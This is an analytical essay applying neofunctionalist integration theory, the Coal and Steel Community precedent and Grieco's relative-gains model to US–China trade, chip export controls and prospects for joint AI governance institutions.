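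Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, Bessent and He can discuss chips, tariffs and AI safety together, which makes it easier to exchange a concession on one for a concession on another. But they negotiate for their own governments, and no third party can draft a compromise for them. A quarrel over trade could also interrupt the AI talks, and the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

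The Board of Trade shows that the two governments can build a standing body quickly when they want one. They chartered it in May, it met by video on 13 November, and its agriculture group met in Beijing ten days later, as Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026) reports. But it handles only "non-sensitive" goods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* calls the two boards "a management device" and argues that they exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls. If so, the best-organised body the two countries share has no authority over AI.

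### Bodies with more members

A larger organisation might serve as the joint institution with its own powers that the two governments have not built. After the Washington summit, China's foreign ministry said that it wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and that it was also willing to keep talking to the United States directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

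The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The first is a scientific panel of 40 experts that reports each year on what is known about AI's risks and benefits. Yoshua Bengio, who helped convene the IDAIS meetings, is a co-chair. The members serve in a personal capacity, independent of their governments, which gives the panel one feature of a supranational body. But its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it, and the United States voted against appointing its members. The second, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum where governments, companies and others exchange views. It can summarize the discussion but cannot make binding decisions.

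The World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China created, does not include the United States, so even a strong version of it could not bind both countries. Roytburg describes its purpose as sharing AI with developing countries so that a few American companies do not dominate. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan, a founding member, warned that safety measures must not become a means of denying technology to others. An organisation with these priorities might grow without ever taking on the job of restraining AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators treated China's new AI partnerships as a gain in its contest with Washington, which makes American membership even less likely.

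The United States was one of the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, but China is not a member. The institutes compare methods and run joint tests of models, but each answers to its own government. Chinese membership would bring more specialists into contact with one another, but it would not give the network any authority over what they test.

| Arrangement | Who can propose measures | Binding decisions | Independent staff | Compulsory jurisdiction |
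|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Authority, 1952 | Its own members | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the Court |
| US–China AI dialogue | The two governments | None | None announced | None |
| US–China incident channel | The two governments | None announced | None announced | None |
| Military understanding, November 2026 | The two leaders | Unwritten commitment | None | None |
| UN scientific panel | Its experts, who may inform but not prescribe | None | Experts serve in a personal capacity | None |
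| UN Global Dialogue | Governments and other participants | None | No independent decision-makers | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Member institutes | None | National employees | None |

### A missing condition that governments could supply

This condition is further from being met than pluralism or compatible aims. The United States and China share no institution with any of the four powers over AI, unless one counts the UN panel's independent experts, whom Washington did not want. Cultivated spillover requires such an institution to promote it, so it is impossible for now. Companies, scientists or national officials can still push for more cooperation, but they would have to persuade both governments directly.

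However, governments can create an institution much faster than they can change a political system. The six founders of the Coal and Steel Community signed its treaty less than a year after France proposed it. The United States and China could begin with something weaker than the High Authority, such as a small joint staff for the incident channel. The staff could propose what counts as an incident, put questions to both governments, and report publicly when it received no answer. It could not give orders, but it would have a professional interest in making the channel work and a reason to ask for more information when the channel did not work.

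Neither government has proposed a joint institution with powers of its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came somewhat closer at the Security Council in September. According to Roytburg, he suggested that countries first agree on small matters, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts, which require the least from them. A verification system would need inspectors, who would soon run into limits on what they were allowed to see.

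## Economic interdependence in general and in AI

Even a weak joint staff could gain new tasks if its first task kept failing without them. Neofunctionalists expected this pressure to come from economic interdependence, which can mean either a high rate of transactions between countries or functional interdependence, a link between their tasks. Heavy trade doesn't guarantee such a link, and countries that hardly trade can have one, for example if they share a polluted river.

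### The ideal task for spillover

In his part of the encyclopedia article by Haas and colleagues, Haas wrote that the task most likely to lead to spillover is closely related to people's economic welfare, begins with specific requirements, and is broad enough that nobody can meet those requirements without new powers. His examples included unifying railway rates and removing import quotas in fixed steps. He thought that standardising railway rolling stock or road signs was too trivial to lead to spillover. He observed that joint work on defence and armaments spilled over less than common markets did.

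| Task | Related to welfare | Specific | Important | Needs new powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common coal market | Yes, through jobs, heating and steel | Yes | Yes | Yes, over freight rates |
| Standard road signs | Slightly | Yes | No | No |
| US–China AI incident channel | Only indirectly | Not until the two sides define an incident | Potentially | Probably |

The incident channel meets the last criterion better than one might expect. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese system, Chinese officials would want the logs to check the American account. To understand the logs, they would need to know how the company had tested the agent, and after a third or fourth accident they would probably ask for common rules on testing. Because such rules would be close to restraint, this is the most plausible route for functional spillover between the two countries on AI.

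The hotline meets the welfare condition less well. When a railway charged foreign customers extra to carry coal, the charge showed up on every invoice a steelworks received. A hotline may go unused for a year without anyone learning whether it works, and its first failure would probably come during a crisis, when governments are least willing to hand over logs. No firm loses money in the meantime, so few people outside government have a reason to complain.

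### Why trade alone does not integrate countries

Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, but the two countries have no joint body like the High Authority. Firms that profit from trade don't need a common authority unless they face an obstacle their own government can't remove. Hanrieder pointed out in 1968 that complete unions of formerly sovereign states had become rarer in the modern age, even as contact between states grew. He listed restrictions on travel and migration among the ways governments deliberately reduce their dependence.

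*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that global networks often run through a few hubs, and that a government with legal power over a hub can use it to watch what others do or to cut them off. In 2012, under American pressure, the European Union ordered SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, to disconnect Iranian banks. Iran needed SWIFT far more than Europe needed Iran, so Iran's dependence gave it no influence over the decision.

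Dale Copeland argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that expectations about future trade matter as much as the amount of trade. Dependence encourages peace when leaders expect trade to continue, but makes conflict more likely when they expect to lose it. One of his main cases is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States. After Washington cut off supplies in 1941, Japanese leaders chose war over slow decline.

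Similar reasoning applies to a company choosing chips. Suppose a Chinese laboratory would get 100 units of useful work from American chips if supplies continued and 20 if Washington cut them off, while Chinese chips would give it 50 in either case. If *p* is the probability that supplies continue, American chips are the better choice only if

100*p* + 20(1 − *p*) > 50,

which means that *p* must be above 37.5 per cent. Each new export control lowers *p*. Once it falls below that level, the laboratory does better with Chinese chips even though American ones are twice as good, and it then has little reason to care about rules for American supplies.

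### Trade between the United States and China

By the neofunctionalists' measure, trade between the two countries has been getting less favourable to integration for years. China supplied about 22 per cent of American goods imports in 2017 and about 13 per cent in 2024. In the spring of 2025, the two governments briefly raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent. The American goods deficit with China fell by about a third that year, to roughly $202 billion.

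Chinese exports to the United States were worth $33.8 billion in November 2025, 28.6 per cent less than a year earlier, according to TRT World's *China's trade surplus blows past $1T as export surge masks US slump*. China's exports to the whole world that month were worth $330.3 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why did China's trade surplus top $1 trillion for the first time* (2025). The United States therefore took about a tenth of China's exports that month, down from nearly a fifth in 2018.

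Trade seems to have partly recovered since. China had a surplus of $32.71 billion with the United States in October 2026, according to Head Topics' *China's trade surplus tops US$1 trillion as AI boom drives exports* (2026). Its exports to the United States equalled that surplus plus its imports from the United States, so they were probably well above their level of November 2025. But China's exports to all countries had risen by 35.2 per cent in a year, helped by the construction of AI data centres worldwide, so the American share may not have grown. A share of about a tenth is much closer to LAFTA's when it started than to the EEC's 30 per cent in 1958.

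These figures understate how much the United States still depends on China. The United States imported $399.3 billion of goods and services in total in July 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau and U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services*, 2026), and many of the goods it now buys from Vietnam or Mexico contain Chinese parts. But an American importer with a Vietnamese supplier has no Chinese partner to lobby with for common rules.

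The Board of Trade is the main attempt to increase trade again. It has negotiated tariff cuts on $30 billion of each country's imports from the other, which is less than China sold to the United States in November 2025 alone. The first accounts of the Shenzhen summit gave no start date for the cuts, and work on a similar framework for investment was slow, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China has said it will buy more American farm goods only if the tariff cuts go ahead. The two governments created that link by bargaining, and China can import soybeans whether or not Washington lowers its tariffs, so the link creates no functional pressure for the Board to take on new tasks.

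New barriers are likely. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. American lawmakers were also close to agreeing to ban Chinese cars.

### Chips and rented computing power

Chinese AI developers depend heavily on American chips. China's top laboratories still train their flagship models mostly on Nvidia hardware, and the country is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips, according to the Hindustan Times article *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

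Washington began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies then rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. A 2023 rule banned exports of chips to third countries "for" a Chinese company, but it was unclear whether this covered renting (The National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close the gap, and it now maintains that such renting has been illegal since 2023. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, therefore also runs a department behind the newest restrictions on Chinese AI.

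The rule took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the exact threshold, which is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small cluster for training AI. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil also need a licence unless the buyer is American-owned.

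The rule can apply even to chips already in a data centre if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who its customers are. Washington can therefore both cut Chinese companies off and learn who is renting from whom, which are the two powers that Farrell and Newman described.

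Chinese developers rely heavily on rented computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that it makes up about a fifth of China's supply, and about a third of the supply in clusters large enough to train frontier models. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that it will make up a quarter of total supply by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk estimates that blocking each tenth of the rented supply would set China's frontier computing power back by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

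Enforcement is uncertain, however. Data centres can keep serving Chinese companies without a licence if the chips run only commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for an app, and BIS will have to judge which uses qualify. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Jensen Huang, a prominent opponent of strict chip controls, also returned as Nvidia's chief executive with Trump's help on 23 November, eleven days after he resigned.

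The American chip controls illustrate functional interdependence well. Restricting chip sales could not achieve its purpose while Chinese companies could rent the same chips abroad, so the US government extended its authority from one activity to the next. Coal and freight were similarly linked in the 1950s. But member states already shared the Coal and Steel Community's first task, so pressure to extend it could enlarge a joint institution. The chip controls were an American policy directed at China, so the same pressure enlarged the powers of the US government.

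China has responded mainly by trying to reduce its need for American chips. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, as reported by the Hindustan Times. Huawei plans to make only about 750,000 of its latest chips this year, far fewer than its customers want. Some Chinese companies are also looking for computing power in Europe and the United States through local firms without obvious ties to China. That would secretly prolong their dependence, and a local firm that hides its Chinese customers from Washington is unlikely to campaign for joint inspection.

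Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares how much computing power is installed in the United States with how much Chinese firms can use. Under strict controls, Rhodium expects the American figure to be 17 times the Chinese one in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times if it grows quickly. Under looser controls, the ratios are 5 and 3. Producing more chips in China would therefore shrink the gap far more under strict controls. If these estimates are roughly right, strict controls slow China down but also give it a much stronger reason to stop depending on foreign chips.

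### Minerals and the trade truce

China also has chokepoints. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use these materials in products ranging from semiconductors to military equipment. China also dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other products.

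In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American controls on chips. It imposed export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, then extended them that October and added some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, as The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of that month, the two sides agreed to a one-year truce under which China suspended the ban and the October controls.

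The governments have since extended the truce only to 10 January 2027. China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony runs until 27 January. Exporters still need licences, and China has kept its ban on sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). These deadlines are much too soon for a manufacturer that must decide where to buy its materials for the next ten years. In Copeland's terms, the truce keeps trade going but gives little confidence that trade will continue.

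American manufacturers would probably welcome joint rules on mineral licences, with fixed deadlines and a way to appeal, but the US government has put more effort into finding other suppliers. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price. American officials have also urged other large economies to rely less on China.

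### Researchers, investment and copied models

Researchers are the closest link between the two countries' AI industries. In 2022, people with first degrees from China made up 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those with American first degrees, according to the *Global AI Talent Tracker* of MacroPolo, an American think tank. These researchers' careers depend on travelling and publishing freely, so they might ask for common rules on visas and research security. But both governments have treated their movement as a risk. In early 2025, for example, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States, which is the kind of restriction on contact that Hanrieder had in mind.

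Investment creates even less pressure for joint rules. Since January 2025 a US Treasury regulation has barred Americans from investing in some Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, chips or quantum computers. The remaining investors mostly want their own government not to restrict them.

Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are popular with American companies. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. This exchange creates very little dependence, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if relations between the two countries collapse. American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese models since July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3. Business Standard reports that at least one leading Chinese laboratory fears a ban.

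The dispute over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one, comes closer to functional interdependence. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu. Moonshot had earlier attributed Kimi K3's gains to a new design and denied that they came from distillation. Z.AI's next flagship model has fallen behind schedule partly because American safeguards against distillation have improved, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

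Copying also affects safety. An American company may spend months training a model to refuse requests about biological weapons, but a developer who copies the model's abilities may not copy the refusals. American safety rules then protect people less unless Chinese developers follow similar ones. That would be a good reason for joint standards, but American companies have so far responded by making their models harder to copy.

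The same problem arises with slowing AI development. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls think AI may soon be able to improve itself so rapidly that governments should limit the speed of development, but that the United States can slow down only if China does too. If American restraint depends on China in this way, a neofunctionalist would expect people who want restraint to demand joint limits. Supporters of strict controls instead want to slow China by denying it chips, which would make an agreement harder to reach unless it worked well enough that none was needed.

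### Have the chokepoints already led to cooperation?

The best counterargument is that mutual dependence has already made the two governments bargain. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its trade blacklist. China announced its wider rare earth controls ten days later, and Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. Within a month, the two governments agreed to suspend all three. The Straits Times credits Chinese mineral controls with helping make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

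China showed signs of similar caution in November 2026. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the new chip rule violated understandings between Trump and Xi, but a week later it extended the pause on its minerals ban. Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation will also help keep the United States from fully enforcing its controls. Each side can hurt the other badly, and this seems to have limited how far either will go.

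This is real cooperation, and it did not need free interest groups or a joint institution. But the two governments only promised not to use certain economic measures against each other for a limited time, and each kept full authority over its own controls. Nobody has the power to decide whether the chip rule broke the truce, whereas in Europe a similar question would have gone to the European Court of Justice.

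The need to settle such disputes could create pressure for a stronger joint body, but there has been little sign of this pressure. In August 2023 the two countries' commerce departments began exchanging information about how they enforced export controls. The exchange gained no authority over the controls, and in 2025 each government introduced major new ones without the other's agreement.

Bargains based on chokepoints may also weaken over time. If Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's, or American mines can replace Chinese ones, the side that no longer depends on the other will have less reason to renew the truce. In the Coal and Steel Community, by contrast, French steelmakers who came to rely on German coal had more reason to keep the common market working.

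The rate of transactions is therefore unfavourable to spillover. Trade between the two countries is still very large, but it makes up a much smaller share of each country's total trade than it did a decade ago, partly because both governments want that share to fall. Functional interdependence is stronger, especially in AI, where each country's safety rules and any limits it accepts depend on what developers in the other country do. So far, though, these links have led both governments to extend their own controls and look for other suppliers. The links would be more likely to produce demand for joint rules if companies on both sides expected to depend on each other for years, but a truce that runs out in January gives them little reason to expect that.

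## Security, trust and equality between the partners

In the 1950s, few people expected the six members of the Coal and Steel Community to fight one another again, which is partly why a French steelworks could plan on German coal for years ahead. Early neofunctionalists took this peace for granted. They also tended to assume that all members would gain about equally, and they thought integration was more promising between partners of similar size. The United States and China are closer in size than most pairs of countries, but they might go to war, and each pays attention to how much the other gains.

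### The assumption that nobody will use force

By 2002 Schmitter had made the assumption about force explicit. In his account, the members of the European Union need a Commission and a court to check that they keep their agreements, because they do not trust one another to do so. But they trust that no member will use or threaten force to get its way, so they care less than other states about which of them gains most.

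Distrust over compliance can strengthen a joint institution, while fear of attack usually works against one. A government that suspects its neighbour of secretly subsidising steel has a reason to want an inspector with strong powers. But if it fears the neighbour's army, it has a reason to keep the inspector out of its own factories, because the findings might help that army.

The six could leave defence out of their Community because NATO, the American-led alliance, protected them from the Soviet Union and helped to reconcile France with West Germany. No outside power could do this for the United States and China, because each is the other's strongest military rival. China claims Taiwan and has never renounced the use of force to take it. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and leaves open whether it would defend the island. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in 2023 that Xi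 had told China's armed forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade.

Schmitter's model allows for bluff and brinkmanship but assumes that the partners do not use physical coercion to enforce joint decisions, which he wrote "would make the model irrelevant". Strictly speaking, it therefore makes no prediction about two countries that might fight. Anyone who uses neofunctionalism to argue that technical cooperation between the United States and China will not lead to restraint needs a separate reason to think that fear of war hinders spillover. Most such reasons come from the theory's critics.

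States can also integrate their defence, at least for a time, if they fear a common enemy more than they fear each other. According to Haas and colleagues, NATO's founders did not intend to integrate their armed forces when they planned the alliance in 1948. Joint commands and procurement grew during the Korean War, when the members realised how weak they were. After 1953 integration continued mainly where it saved a lot of money, and in the early 1960s a dispute over control of nuclear weapons began to reverse it.

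Uncontrolled AI might be a common enemy for the United States and China, as the Soviet army was for Western governments. But American and Chinese developers are themselves building the AI systems most likely to escape control, partly to stay ahead of each other.

### Hoffmann's artichoke

Stanley Hoffmann's *Obstinate or Obsolete?* (1966) explained why success in trade might not carry over into security. It contrasted a "logic of integration" with a "logic of diversity". Under the first, a government tolerates losses on some issues, such as wheat, because it expects to gain overall by making more on others, such as cars. Under the second, no gain on lesser issues makes up for a loss on a vital one, so a government would not give up control of its army for any increase in car exports.

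Hoffmann compared Monnet's strategy for uniting Europe to eating an artichoke leaf by leaf, with governments giving up small pieces of sovereignty that they would hardly miss. He thought governments would guard the heart, the core of their sovereignty, more closely as the leaves disappeared. If he was right, successful cooperation on minor matters can make governments more resistant to the next step, because they can see where it leads.

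He also expected quarrels over vital issues to spread into areas where cooperation had been going well. This has happened between the United States and China. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several military dialogues. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs and cross-border crime, none of which had caused the dispute. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks on AI, China suspended talks on arms control in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. The new channel for AI incidents could easily be suspended too, most likely during a crisis, when both sides would need it most.

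Haas partly accepted this criticism. *Regional Integration* (1969), a review of the theory's first decade, quotes his 1967 conclusion that France had seen a rebirth of "nationalism and antifunctional high politics". But the same review notes Lindberg's view that de Gaulle's boycott was meant less to stop integration than to give France more influence over it. A government can fight hard over a vital interest and still want the joint scheme to survive.

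The boundary between high and low politics also moves. Coal and steel were materials of war, and the French government presented its 1950 plan as a way to make another war with Germany impossible. Most members of the European Union have since given up their national currencies, which many people once considered essential to sovereignty. So governments do sometimes share authority over vital matters. But European governments still command their own armies after more than seventy years of integration, which fits Schmitter's expectation that most joint organisations stop growing long before they reach such subjects.

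AI falls on both sides of Hoffmann's boundary between low and high politics. A model that finds weaknesses in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair them or help an enemy attack it. Two governments could compare ways of testing that model without giving up much, so technical work on AI safety would start in low politics. Limiting how capable such models may become is close to high politics, because it would also limit the tools available to their armed forces and intelligence agencies.

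### A European army, 1950–54

The European Defence Community is the best test of whether the subject makes this much difference, because it involved the same six countries as the Coal and Steel Community in the same years. After North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, the United States wanted West German soldiers to help defend Western Europe. The French prime minister, René Pleven, did not want a German army, so in October he proposed a European one, in which German soldiers would serve under joint command.

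The six governments signed a treaty in May 1952. It provided for a common budget, a common uniform and a nine-member executive modelled on the High Authority. France could keep separate forces for its colonies, while West Germany would have no national army. By the spring of 1954, West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had approved the treaty, and Italy was waiting for France. On 30 August the French National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to drop the treaty without debating it.

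Some deputies opposed the plan because they could not accept German soldiers in any form so soon after the occupation. Others objected to giving up control of the French army, which had just lost a war in Indochina. Britain had declined to join, so France would have faced Germany without a counterweight of similar size. The danger that had prompted the plan also seemed smaller after Stalin's death and the Korean armistice, both in 1953.

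This is strong evidence for Haas's observation that defence lends itself less to spillover than markets do, because the plan failed even though all six countries had free interest groups, compatible elites and a working supranational institution. But the French government had proposed the plan itself, and four parliaments had accepted it, so governments do not always refuse to share control of their forces. The treaty was also a direct attempt to pool defence, and the governments signed it before the High Authority had started work. The vote therefore shows how hard it is to pool armies in one step, but it is weaker evidence about whether decades of cooperation on other matters might make that easier.

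In October 1954, weeks after the supranational plan failed, the governments agreed to admit West Germany to NATO with its own army. Britain promised to keep troops on the continent, and West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. West Germany thus accepted an important limit on its weapons through an ordinary treaty. It had an unusual reason to accept, because it was still under occupation and wanted its sovereignty back. Neither the United States nor China has a comparable reason to accept a limit on AI.

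For the United States and China, the French vote is most relevant to shared command. If France would not share an army with five friendly neighbours while under American protection, it is very hard to imagine Washington and Beijing giving a joint body authority over military AI. They would give up less under a mutual limit, since each would keep control of the military AI it was still allowed to have.

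### Grieco's formula

Niemann and Schmitter report that critics of neofunctionalism noticed spillover seemed to depend on steady economic growth that benefited all members about equally. Realists, who emphasise that no authority stands above states to protect them, think unequal benefits can prevent cooperation altogether. The American political scientist Joseph Grieco gave this argument its best-known form in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He thought a state cares about relative gains, meaning what it gains compared with its partner, because that partner may later become an enemy.

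Grieco expressed this in a formula. If *V* is a state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them, then the value of the agreement to the state is

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*).

Suppose an agreement gives one state 3 and its partner 5. If *k* is 0.5, the agreement is worth 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 to the first state, so that state should sign. If *k* is 2, the agreement is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, so the state should refuse, even though signing would make it better off in absolute terms. The break-even point is *k* = 1.5.

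A small payment from the partner can make the agreement worthwhile for the first state. If the partner pays *t*, the first state gains 3 + *t*, the partner gains 5 − *t*, and the gap shrinks by 2*t*. With *k* at 2, the value to the first state becomes −1 + 5*t*, which is positive when *t* is more than 0.2. Sensitivity to relative gains is therefore less of an obstacle when states can measure what each has gained and transfer some of it. They can do this much more easily with tariffs or farm subsidies than with knowledge of how to build an AI system, because that knowledge can't be given back.

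By the same formula, a state might accept a loss if its rival loses more. If a state loses 1 from a policy and its rival loses 3, the policy's value to the state is −1 + 2*k*, which is positive whenever *k* is above 0.5. American chip controls reduce American companies' sales, but by this reasoning they can make sense if they set China back more.

A limit on AI could fail for the same reason. Suppose a common ceiling on capabilities made each country safer by 6, but lost progress set the United States back by 5 and China, which is behind, by only 1. The United States would gain 1 overall and China would gain 5. Both governments would sign if they cared only about their own gains, but by Grieco's formula, the American government would sign only if its *k* was below 0.25.

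Grieco thought *k* was always above zero, even between allies, but that it varied. He expected it to be higher if the partner was a long-standing adversary, if the subject was security, if the state's relative power had been declining, and if it was easy to turn the gains into power in other fields. Three of these conditions apply to the United States and China on AI. They are adversaries, advances in AI have military uses, and a general-purpose model is useful in almost every field. The condition about decline is doubtful, because each country has some grounds for thinking its position is improving.

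Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula does not always support his claim that a state will stay out of an agreement if its partner gains relatively more. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25 and its partner 60, with *k* at 0.7. The formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is positive, so the state should cooperate despite the large gap.

Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco ignored what happens without an agreement. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Similarly, if American leaders came to believe that an uncontrolled race would probably end in disaster, they might still prefer an agreement that favoured China to no agreement. They could then care as much as ever about relative gains and still accept restraint. This is a good reply to Grieco, but it applies only if leaders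 take the danger much more seriously than they did at the autumn summits.

### Do two rivals have to care this much?

Duncan Snidal and Robert Powell accepted that relative gains can matter but argued that they matter less often than realists think. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Snidal found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but has less effect when more states are involved.

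To see why, suppose that two states again gain 3 and 5, while a third stays out and gains nothing. If the first state compares its gain of 3 with the other two states' average of 2.5, it comes out ahead. With *k* at 2, the agreement is now worth 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4 to it, compared with −1 when there were only two states. It still gains 2 less than its partner, but it gains 3 more than the outsider.

The United States and China are close to the two-state case, in which Snidal agrees with the realists. Other countries have AI companies, but none is a comparable rival to both. If the United States compares itself only with China, a third state makes no difference. Safety is also an unusual benefit because countries outside the agreement would share it. If the United States and China limited their most dangerous systems, a third country would become safer without giving anything up. It would therefore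 gain more than either of them, so adding it to the comparison would not make the agreement more attractive.

Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the states are not in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. Limits on AI capabilities may well have this structure, since each country could be tempted to keep developing whether or not the other stopped. Warnings about an AI agent that has escaped control probably do not, because an American official who warns China may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding even if China never sends a warning in return. On Snidal's reasoning, the incident channel should survive a good deal of rivalry that would end an agreement on capabilities.

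Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern for relative gains to the constraints that states face. He argued that a government may care only about its own well-being and still worry about a partner's larger gain if the partner could later use it to win a war. If war would be too destructive to be worth fighting, the same gap is harmless. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a political scientist's essay on the debate, concludes that many participants treated concern for relative gains as a cause of conflict between states, when it is an effect of threats to their security.

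Powell's argument fits Schmitter's account of Europe well. France could tolerate West Germany's faster economic growth in the 1950s because Germany was unlikely to use its new wealth to attack. In Grieco's formula, this safety from attack brought *k* close to zero.

Grieco was not fully persuaded by either reply. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, he called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. He thought Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his main result did not depend on those assumptions. Grieco's objection to Powell's model seems right for AI. Even if war were impossible, American leaders might fear that a China with better AI could pressure them through trade or cyberattacks.

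It is harder to judge whether force is a realistic option between the United States and China. Both have nuclear weapons, so a full-scale war would be disastrous for each. A war over Taiwan would probably also halt production at the factories that make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Powell's reasoning suggests that the prospect of such damage should make both governments worry less about relative gains. But both still plan for a war over Taiwan, perhaps one they would try to fight without nuclear weapons.

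Military AI makes relative gains more important in such a war. In 2023 the US Defense Department started a programme called Replicator to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous drones and other systems, which it said was a response to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Chinese military planners have written for years about "intelligentised" warfare. If better AI lets one side find targets or break into networks faster, a lead in AI could become a battlefield advantage within months, much sooner than a lead in steel production would have.

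After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described an understanding that humans would take part in major military decisions. This may reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it leaves both sides free to build more capable weapons, so each government still has reason to worry that the other will pull ahead.

### Two partners of similar size

Symmetry is the only condition in this group that the United States and China might come close to meeting. Haas and Schmitter put relative size first among their background conditions in 1964, and Nye later looked for economic equality. At market exchange rates, China's economy was about an eighth the size of the American economy in 2000, about three-quarters in 2021 and a little under two-thirds in 2024. The two economies are much closer in size than those of Brazil and Paraguay were in LAFTA.

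The two countries are less equal in other respects. The United States spends roughly three times as much as China on its armed forces, by common estimates, and its AI developers have far more computing power. Schmitter's later model also includes changes in relative size, because members are more likely to think the benefits fair when their relative positions stay the same. On this measure, China's rapid rise and later slowdown make spillover less likely. AI could change the two countries' relative positions even faster.

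Equality also has a different effect when there are only two partners. In the EEC, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A Commission proposal needed twelve of the seventeen votes to pass by majority. West Germany and Italy could outvote France with Belgian and Dutch support, but France could join a different majority on the next issue, so no large member had to expect that it would always lose.

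Equality among several states makes it easier for them to accept majority decisions, but two equal partners cannot form such majorities. Each can veto any decision unless they let an independent official decide between them.

A two-member scheme also lacks small states, which have been among the strongest supporters of joint institutions. Schmitter notes that the smaller members of the European Union tend to favour giving the Commission more authority. Hoffmann had explained such support by pointing out that small countries have fewer vital interests abroad to protect, and little chance of influencing larger neighbours without common institutions. He compared the supranational officials who had to deal with big powers to Jonahs "trying to turn whales into jellyfish", and doubted that the method could satisfy such powers for long. His doubt applies to both the United States and China, the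 two largest powers.

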